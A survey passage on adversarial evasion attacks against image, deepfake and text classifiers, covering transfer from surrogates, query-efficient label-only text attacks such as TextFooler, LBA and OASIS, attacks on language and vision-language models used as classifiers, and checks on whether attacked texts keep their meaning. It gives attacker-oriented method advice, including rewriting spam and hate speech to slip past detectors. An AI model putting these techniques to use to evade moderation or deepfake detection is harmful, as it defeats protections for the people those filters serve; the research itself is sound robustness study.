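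Mamede and colleagues measured more precisely what surrogate and target should have in common. They trained 60 detectors of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered pictures of people, using every combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. They attacked each detector with a budget of 8/255 and tested the resulting images on all the others.

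The attacks were a version of AutoAttack and a Carlini-Wagner-style attack that averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts, size changes and noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
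| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| General type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Shared pretraining is especially useful to an attacker because many developers start from the same public networks. Fine-tuning for a new task apparently leaves some of the original weaknesses in place. The best surrogate depends on the attack. AutoAttack benefited most from a matching architecture, and the other attack from matching pretraining and data. But Mamede and colleagues trained each of the 60 configurations only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

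Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images against their own surrogates. Averaged over all other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.2% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 19.5%. Random transformations probably helped the Carlini-Wagner attack, as they do in DIM. It was also designed to push images past the surrogate's decision boundary by a margin, so that they can still fool a target whose boundary is slightly different.

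### Robust surrogates

Most transfer studies use undefended surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum also tried defended ones in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first posted in November 2025). They ran nine attacks on a total of 181 models, with the usual ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the average increase in the target's error rate, in percentage points. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness among the defended models for each dataset.

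| Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The attacker does best when the surrogate matches the target. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate, while the defender chooses whether to use a defended model. Allowing the attacker to use defended surrogates raised the expected damage, measured as the increase in error rate, from 4.61 to 17.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (a factor of 3.73) and from 3.67 to 7.89 points on ImageNet (a factor of 2.15). Earlier tests therefore greatly underestimated these attacks, but the defended CIFAR-10 models still classified about 70% of the attacked images correctly.

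Keeping the choice of model secret helped the defender only slightly. In the full game, an attacker who knew whether the target was defended gained nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

The surrogate doesn't seem to have to be exceptionally robust for an attack to transfer. Fenaux and colleagues attacked ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates of varying robustness. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, these results rule out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

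Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both types of target. They used four surrogates and eight targets of each type, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a momentum method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input image. The table shows the targets' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

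| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

This seems to contradict the finding by Fenaux and colleagues that defended surrogates are much worse against undefended targets. The budgets probably explain much of the difference. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of only 2/255 and then attacked them with changes of 16/255. The targets were nearly defenceless at this budget, since even at 5/255 a direct PGD attack left most of their adversarially trained networks with less than 13% accuracy.

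Results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues also suggest that robust surrogates work well with large budgets. At 16/255, PGD on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled four undefended networks on 78.5% of images on average. At 4/255, PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images, and PGD on the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4%. A shared architecture therefore helps little when only one of the networks is robust.

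When attacks were transferred between different adversarially trained networks with a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images and OPS on 5.9%. The transformations that greatly help OPS with undefended surrogates made almost no difference. Direct PGD attacks on the same four networks succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, so transferred attacks fooled them on only a minority of the images they were vulnerable to.

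The usual explanation is that robust networks learn similar features. Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced two networks' decisions about a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained network relied mostly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one also relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the adversarially trained network has to disrupt parts of the bird that other networks probably use too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues similarly found that the sensitive pixels of different robust networks overlapped more than those of ordinary networks. These maps fit the explanation, but they don't prove that the overlap causes the transfer.

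Attacks can also transfer between ordinary networks if both have learned the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

Defences that clean an image before classification can also share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked one such filter and tested the resulting images on eight others, including blurring, JPEG compression and several filters based on image-generating models. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the average success rate was 80.4%, but the attacker had an advantage because the same undefended ResNet-50 classified the images after every filter.

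### Sparse perturbations

These comparisons of modern transfer attacks all use ℓ∞ budgets, and there is much less evidence on sparse changes. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* included the elastic-net attack. VGG networks were again the best surrogates, and transfer was again asymmetric. But this attack's perturbations are often not very sparse, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that alter only a few pixels.

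The sparsest attacks probably transfer poorly. σ-zero, for example, makes as few changes as it can, so its adversarial examples lie close to the surrogate's decision boundary and may fail on a target whose boundary is slightly different. Dense minimum-norm attacks have the same problem. An attacker who wants sparse changes to transfer should therefore fix the number of pixels and use all of them to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong label.

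### Combining transfer with queries

If the attacker can query the target, the simplest way to combine transfer with queries is to prepare several adversarial examples on different surrogates and submit them until one works. Mamede and colleagues calculated how often at least one of their examples would fool each detector. Using all the other detectors as surrogates and both attacks produced 118 examples per image, and the average success rate was 96.4%. An attacker would therefore need at most 118 label-only queries per image.

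The test also excluded every surrogate that shared the target's architecture or was trained on all types of manipulated image. At least one adversarial example still worked for 64.5% of images on average. The attacker would then need at most 60 queries per image, or 80 against detectors trained on all types of manipulation. Many examples fail against a given target, but those from different surrogates fail on different images, so a low average success rate for single surrogates is poor evidence that the target is safe.

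A query attack can also start from a transferred example. If the example fools the target, a label-only attack can start there and reduce the perturbation. This is a much better start than random noise because the image is already close to the original. If the example doesn't fool the target, a score-based attack can still start from it and look for further changes that lower the true class's score.

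A third option is to use the surrogate's gradient to guide the search. In *Improving Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-Based Prior* (2019), query directions are partly random and partly aligned with the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate's gradient gets more weight the more closely it appears to match the target's, and the method relies on random directions when the match is poor.

A surrogate can save many queries even when its gradient matches the target's poorly. The NES gradient estimate from m random directions has a cosine of about √(m/d) with the true gradient, where d is the number of values in the image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a cosine of 0.1 takes about 1,500 directions. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gives an equally good direction without any queries.

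### Vision-language models as classifiers

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text, so a developer can use it as a classifier by asking a fixed question. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2, which is given an image of a red traffic light and must answer whether to stop or go. The attack uses PGD to raise the logit for "go" relative to "stop". After four steps the "stop" logit was still 1.3 higher, but the "go" logit was 4.2 higher after eight steps and 8.1 higher after 20.

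Such a model can output any word in its vocabulary, including words the developer never planned for. NVIDIA also made it output "eject". These attacks used the model's own gradients, so they don't show whether the altered images would work against another model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between versions of a question-answering model based on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They changed only the visual encoder, the part that converts an image into numbers for the language model. Attacks made with one adversarially trained encoder carried over to others, but attacks made with the ordinary encoder carried over poorly to the adversarially trained ones. This matches the pattern for image classifiers, but these versions all shared a language model, and a real attacker's substitute might use a different one from the target.

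## How text attacks are built

Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't change it in the small steps that gradient attacks on images depend on. Raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 gives another valid image, but no word is a comparably small step away from "good". Neural networks turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no word, and the nearest real word may ruin the grammar or the meaning. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that even replacing every word with a close neighbour, the equivalent of a faint change to every pixel, produces sentences that look odd to a reader.

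A norm is a poor way to limit changes to text, because readers can see every change and even a tiny one can alter the true label. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of changing "she" to "he" when a classifier has to identify the gender of a text's subject. The correct answer changes too, so the attack fails. Text attacks therefore replace the norm with rules, such as a limit on the share of words changed or a minimum score for similarity of meaning. These rules only roughly approximate human judgement.

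### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, introduced a software library that builds every attack from four parts:

- **Goal:** the result that counts as success, such as any wrong label.
- **Transformations:** the edits the attack may try, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
- **Constraints:** the conditions an edited text has to meet, such as correct grammar or a similar meaning.
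- **Search method:** the procedure for choosing which edits to test and combine.

They described 16 published attacks in this way and found that new attacks often add only one or two new parts to existing ones.

Attacks need a search because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words, each with T substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, because each word can stay as it is or take one of T other forms. Ten synonyms at each of 20 positions give 11²⁰ − 1 versions, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Testing them all at a million queries per second would take about 21 million years. Limiting the attacker to at most three changed words reduces the number to about 1.16 million, which is still far too many queries for one sentence.

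### Editing characters, words and sentences

Character edits insert, delete or swap letters, or replace a letter with a neighbouring key or a lookalike symbol. People can usually still read the altered word, but a classifier may not recognise it. Word edits mostly replace words with synonyms, though some attacks also insert words or merge neighbouring ones. Sentence edits paraphrase a sentence or add a distracting one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) also describes universal triggers, short word sequences that cause errors when added to many different texts. They are the textual counterpart of universal image perturbations and can transfer to other models.

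Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed in *HotFlip* that gradients can still help an attacker choose between edits. Their main target was a classifier that reads text character by character and represents each character as a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet, with 1 for the symbol present and 0 for all others. Replacing "d" with "P" changes the entry for "d" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "P" from 0 to 1, so the loss rises by roughly the gradient entry for "P" minus the one for "d". One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement in the text. The estimates are rough because replacing a character is not a small step.

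HotFlip combines several edits using beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and tries to improve each of them. Ten edits take about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Measuring the effect of every edit directly would take about 1.4 million forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

On AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items when it could change up to 10% of the characters, even when it had to make the classifier at least 90% confident in the wrong label. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

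A version that replaced whole words did much worse. It allowed only substitutes with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it did not replace common words such as "the". Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues found adversarial examples with one or two changed words for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Later word attacks succeed far more often, probably in large part because they are allowed to change more words.

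### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs the classifier's scores but no gradients. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with the review "Perfect performance by the actor". The target is a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and it labels the review positive with 99% confidence. The steps are as follows, with made-up scores for the intermediate results:

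1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and query the classifier. Suppose the positive score falls from 0.99 to 0.60 without "perfect", to 0.93 without "performance" and to 0.96 without "actor". "Perfect" is then the most important word, with a fall of 0.39. The attack ignores common words such as "by" and "the".
2. **Propose synonyms.** Find up to 50 words whose embeddings are closest to that of "perfect", using embeddings that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. These might include "spotless", "flawless" and "perfectly".
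3. **Filter them.** Remove words with a different part of speech, such as "perfectly". Then remove any word that changes the sentence's meaning too much, according to a separate network that scores the similarity of two sentences.
4. **Substitute.** Query the classifier with each remaining candidate. If several change the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.
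5. **Stop or continue.** "Spotless performance by the actor" comes back as negative with a confidence of about 100%, so the attack stops. If no candidate had changed the label, the attack would have kept the one that lowered the positive score most and moved on to "performance".

On MR, a set of film-review sentences averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per text. On the longer reviews in IMDB, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed only 6.1% of the words there but needed 1,134 queries per text.

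### Finding important words with fewer queries

Ranking the words of a 200-word review takes 200 queries before the attacker has changed anything. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeats this until one word is left. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert later combined this method with word-by-word ranking in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (September 2025).

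Hybrid Select divides the text into N parts, selects the most influential one, and repeats the process on that part until it is shorter than a tenth of the text. It then tests the remaining words one at a time. With N = 3, narrowing a 200-word review to parts of about 67, 22 and then 7 words takes nine queries, and testing the last few words brings the total to about 17. A sentence-level version starts by removing whole sentences. Dynamic Select chooses N according to the text's length, based on trials with other texts.

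The attacker saves a much smaller share of the total queries than this example suggests, because seventeen queries identify only one important word, while a full ranking orders all the words, and testing synonyms takes further queries. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack. For each target and dataset, success rates were within three percentage points of each other.

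| Target and dataset | Word by word | BinarySelect | Hybrid, N = 3 | Sentence-level hybrid, N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 425 | 484 | 392 | 362 |
| Llama 3, IMDB | 430 | 547 | 427 | 454 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp reviews | 329 | 400 | 346 | 319 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 153 | 153 | 138 | 164 |
| DistilBERT, short film reviews | 50 | 54 | 38 | 38 |

The paper reports savings of up to 25.82% and gives as its example a drop from 484 queries with BinarySelect to 362. The saving over ordinary word-by-word ranking is only 15%. The sentence-level method also changed 9% of the words in this case, instead of 7%. Combining Hybrid and Dynamic Select saved queries too, but on IMDB it cut the success rate against GPT-2 from 90% to 69%.

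### Substitutes that fit the context

TextFooler proposes the same synonyms for "perfect" in every sentence, and its filters must then remove the ones that don't fit. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its candidates from BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. The attack leaves the original word visible, because if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT would score "dog" just as highly. A single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position in the text.

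BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences, so for sentiment classifiers the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. The table compares the attack with TextFooler and with a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Each entry gives the accuracy left after the attack, the share of words changed and the average number of queries, all for BERT classifiers.

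| Dataset (original accuracy) | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (95.6%) | 5.1%, 4.1%, 273 | 6.6%, 12.8%, 743 | 31.0%, 10.1%, 6,137 |
| IMDB (90.9%) | 11.4%, 4.4%, 454 | 13.6%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 45.7%, 4.9%, 6,493 |
| AG News (94.2%) | 10.6%, 15.4%, 213 | 12.5%, 22.0%, 357 | 51%, 16.9%, 3,495 |

BERT-Attack was only slightly more damaging than TextFooler, but it changed fewer words and used fewer queries. The genetic attack's IMDB result comes from only 50 reviews.

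### Genetic and swarm search

TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace one word at a time and never revisit an earlier choice. Population methods work on many altered versions of the text at once. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced. It builds each new generation by picking pairs of texts, favoring those closer to fooling the classifier, and taking each word at random from one of the two. It also replaces one more word in each new text. It considers up to eight close synonyms for that word, keeps the four that are most natural in context according to a language model, and uses the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

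This attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, an older type of network, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeatedly making the same kind of replacement in a single text succeeded on only 52%.

Zang and colleagues used particle swarm optimization to choose word substitutions. The attack maintains a swarm of altered texts, called particles, and records the best version of each particle and the best version found by any of them. It updates a particle by copying words from these two records, more from the particle's own best at first and more from the swarm's best later. Substitutes come from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks each meaning of a word into basic units called sememes. Two words can replace each other if one meaning of each has the same sememes. This gives more candidates than a thesaurus, which lists only a few synonyms for many words.

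Papers that introduce a new search method often also change the permitted substitutes, so it is unclear which change helped. Yoo and colleagues therefore tested several search methods on the same sets of substitutes. The table shows each method's success rate and average number of queries when attacking a BERT classifier on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with no query limit. Each column uses different substitutes and constraints (WordNet is a thesaurus).

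| Search method | Embedding synonyms | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 54.3%, 238 |
| Greedy, all words tested at each step | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
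| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

The substitutes and constraints mattered more than the search method. Switching from embedding synonyms to HowNet substitutes raised every method's success rate by 42 to 58 percentage points, while the best and worst search methods in any one setting were less than 25 points apart. Genetic search did worse than greedy search and needed three to six times as many queries. Particle swarm search succeeded most often but used a very large number of queries. With WordNet substitutes, ranking words by the effect of deleting them hardly did better than taking them in random order.

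A recent genetic attack, GAversary, shows why the constraints matter. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady tested it on MR in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (June 2026). It reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, another attack that uses BERT's predictions, reduced it to 27.6%. But GAversary doesn't require substitutes to have the same part of speech or the sentence to keep a similar meaning. It changed 21.4% of the words, compared with 12.9% for BAE, and sometimes replaced "the" with "per". In its original tests, TextFooler reduced a similar classifier's accuracy on MR to 2.8% and changed 14.3% of the words, so GAversary is probably not an advance on the best older attacks.

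### Attacks that see only the label

As with images, label-only attacks on text start from a misclassified version and work back towards the original. *TextDecepter* (2020) was an early attack of this kind. Later attacks mostly follow the procedure that Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, set out a few months afterwards:

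1. **Find a misclassified text.** Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes. The original attack gives up if it has replaced 30% of the words without success.
2. **Restore original words.** Put each original word back on its own and check whether the label is still wrong. Rank the words that pass by how similar the restored text is to the original, and restore them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.
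3. **Improve the similarity.** Use a genetic search to restore more words or find closer synonyms, keeping only texts that are still misclassified.

For example, the attack might replace six words and find four that it could restore individually without the classifier returning the correct label. Restoring all four together may bring back the correct label, so the attack has to query the classifier after each restoration. The genetic search in the last step ranks texts by their similarity to the original, which the attacker can compute without the classifier's scores.

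### LBA

Most label-only attacks improve a text one word at a time without returning to earlier choices, so they can miss better combinations. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that can return to any word it changed at the start. Each round, it proposes a random synonym for one of these words and scores the resulting text on its similarity to the original, the share of words changed, grammar, fluency, and how often changes at that position have appeared in texts that fooled the classifier. It accepts proposals partly at random, with better ones more likely to pass, and sends only accepted texts to the classifier.

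Guo and colleagues tested 500 texts from each of four datasets under three query limits. The table shows the results for a BERT classifier at the lowest and highest limits.

| Dataset | Query limit | Success rate, all label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, best label-only rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
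| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same method to find the first misclassified text. LBA then gets closer to the original than the others do with the same number of queries, especially for long texts and low query limits. The success rates also include heavily altered texts. On AG News with 100 queries, the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues changed an average of 39% of the words.

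LBA also worked on language models used as text classifiers. With 50 queries on MR, the success rate was 89.6% for LLaMA 2, 96.6% for Vicuna and 71.7% for a version of GPT-4o, with 11% to 20% of the words changed. With 200 queries on Yelp, the rates were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%. These models are well behind the best ones of 2026, so the results don't show how vulnerable current models are.

### OASIS

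Different attacks succeed on different texts, so an attacker can gain by trying several. OASIS (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) runs three existing label-only attacks in a fixed order: HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker. They share a limit of 1,000 queries per text. If one attack fails, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries. A result counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity score of at least 0.9.

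A genetic search selected the three attacks from a set of seven by testing sequences on 100 MR texts against BERT. It looked for sequences that combined a high success rate with few changed words. Only 210 ordered sequences of three are possible, and the search ran for ten generations of 30 sequences, so testing every sequence might have taken about as much work.

They then used the same sequence on other datasets and classifiers, with 1,000 texts for each combination. The table shows the success rates of the best single attack and of OASIS, then the share of words OASIS changed. Qwen2.5 is a language model, which they tested both as released and after fine-tuning. Yahoo contains texts in ten categories, and SST-2 contains short film-review texts.

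| Target | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 43.8% → 44.8% (6.9%) | 32.5% → 36.8% (6.0%) | 55.6% → 61.2% (3.9%) | 73.9% → 75.1% (4.0%) |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 47.2% → 48.7% (6.3%) | 53.6% → 60.4% (2.8%) | 49.4% → 51.5% (2.2%) | 38.3% → 40.1% (2.1%) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 37.5% → 42.0% (6.8%) | 40.4% → 41.2% (6.0%) | 55.8% → 56.5% (4.4%) | 61.3% → 64.2% (4.7%) |

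OASIS beat the best single attack every time, but usually by less than five percentage points. The best single attack varied between targets. HQA-Attack did best on DistilBERT and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. On Qwen2.5 as released, LimeAttack did best, and HQA-Attack succeeded on only 16% to 19% of texts. An attacker who doesn't know which attack suits the target therefore gains more from a sequence than the margins in the table.

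The success rates are much lower than those in the LBA tests, mainly because the rules are stricter. On AG News, LBA changed 12.7% of the words on average even at its highest query limit, so many of its successes would break the 10% rule. That rule also forbids any change to a text of fewer than ten words, which makes short texts like those in SST-2 harder to attack.

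## Whether attacked texts keep their meaning, and what resists the attacks

A text attack counts as a success when the classifier's label changes. But if the text's meaning has changed too, the new label may be correct. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example that TextFooler made from a film review. The original praises a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and a BERT classifier labels it positive. TextFooler changes the phrase to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the label changes to negative. Most readers would agree with the new label, since the altered sentence no longer recommends the film, but the success rate still includes it as a classifier error.

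### Similarity and grammar filters

Attacks use automatic filters meant to avoid such cases. The filter uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It computes the cosine of the angle between the lists for the original and altered texts, and rejects the alteration if the cosine is below a threshold. For example, the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96. Changing one word often has little effect on the list for a whole sentence, even if that word expresses the opinion, so a threshold that looks strict can still allow serious changes in meaning. TextFooler also requires a cosine of at least 0.5 between the embeddings of each replaced word and its substitute.

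Grammar filters use a proofreading program such as LanguageTool, which applies thousands of hand-written rules. The attack rejects a substitution if the program finds new errors.

### Matching the filters to human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler on three review datasets and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues on one. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and had ten people rate each one from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

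The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates" or "can't compares". People shown a mixture of original and altered film-review sentences correctly identified which kind each was 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

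The researchers then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its filters. They used further surveys to find the thresholds at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and set it at 0.98 for whole texts. They also added LanguageTool as a grammar filter. The table shows the results before and after these changes.

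| Dataset | Meaning rating | Texts with new grammatical errors | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% → 0% | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% → 0% | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% → 0% | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, raising the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar filter raised it only to 11.6%. With the strict filters in place, a more thorough genetic search raised the success rate only to 12.0% and needed more than 160 times as many queries.

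Most of TextFooler's successes therefore depended on loose filters. But a strict threshold also blocks some substitutions that people would accept, so the share of reviews open to a valid synonym attack is probably higher than the 5% to 14% in the table.

### Later checks by people and by language models

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge short reviews altered by nine word attacks. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks lowered agreement with the original label by about 17 percentage points. Agreement was 85.9% for TextFooler, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and only 55.4% for BAE, which is little better than guessing between two labels.

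A text can keep its label and still lose much of its meaning. TextFooler's examples averaged 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. People suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose a balance of lightly and heavily altered texts, some with up to 40% of their words changed, so these figures don't describe the attacks' typical output.

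Smaller studies have been more favourable. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), human judges gave the original label to 94% of attacked IMDB reviews. The substitute words came from the PWWS attack, whose examples kept their label only 74.8% of the time in the larger study. Text length may explain much of the difference. The larger study used texts of at most 50 words, while a typical IMDB review has about 200, so other sentences still show what the reviewer thought.

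A 2026 check of LBA, the label-only attack by Guo and colleagues, fits this explanation. GPT-4o labelled the examples that LBA had generated against BERT under the lowest query limits, and judged whether it could fully understand them.

| Dataset | Average words | Original texts labelled correctly | Attacked texts labelled correctly | Attacked texts fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
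| AG News | 43 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 152 | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 215 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

Ten volunteers gave similar answers for examples made with a higher query limit, labelling 70.4% of the MR texts and 90.6% of the IMDB texts correctly.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate, which counts only the examples that people judge to have kept their meaning. A rough version for LBA on MR counts only the examples that GPT-4o still labelled correctly. This lowers the success rate from 90.7% to about 60%.

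The difference can be much larger. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a language model's suggestions. On fact-checking texts, it fooled an adversarially trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, essentially every time, and the examples had an average automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. But people who judged a set of examples, almost entirely from this test, found that 63% changed the original meaning, 30% were nonsense and only 7% preserved the meaning, so the real success rate was about 7%. Fazla and colleagues suggest that the language model often proposed words that fitted the sentence but meant something else, including antonyms.

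Using a language model to reword whole phrases seems to preserve meaning better than replacing single words. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two linguists compared examples of both kinds. When they had a preference, they judged the reworded version closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison doesn't show how many reworded texts kept their meaning.

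### Transfer between text models

Synonym attacks transfer only moderately between classifiers. In the original TextFooler tests on IMDB, examples made for one classifier left two others with roughly 75% to 90% accuracy, while a direct attack left BERT with 13.6%. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which probably limits transfer, as it does for minimum-norm image attacks.

Misspellings may transfer more easily to a second classifier if it also fails to recognise the altered word. But language models split unfamiliar words into pieces in different ways, so a misspelling that stops one model from recognising a word may not stop another.

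Rewriting the whole text gives much higher success rates. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that divides the work between several language models. One explains why the classifier chose its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. The cycle repeats up to eight times. Examples that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama 3 then fooled other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time across five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news.

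Some of these successes are probably false. When Sultana and colleagues read the rewritten texts, they found that hateful comments had become less aggressive and that spam often lacked its links and phone numbers. Any good classifier should label a comment as harmless if it is no longer hateful, so the softening would make the examples appear to transfer.

### Spelling correction and input filters

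Spelling correction can undo many character edits before the text reaches the classifier. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Danish Pruthi and colleagues lowered a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% with one well-chosen character edit per text, then restored it to 75% with a network trained to recognise misspelt words. Spelling correction does not stop attacks that substitute synonyms, because the synonyms are spelt correctly.

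Developers can also update a classifier to catch known examples. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) reports that texts from an early attack on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, now receive high toxicity scores. This does not show that the same method would fail if an attacker ran it again.

Fluent rewrites are harder to filter out. Sultana and colleagues tried to detect their rewrites by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, the filter missed 91% to 100% of the rewrites. Paraphrasing each text before classifying it corrected at most a quarter of the errors.

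### Adversarial training on text

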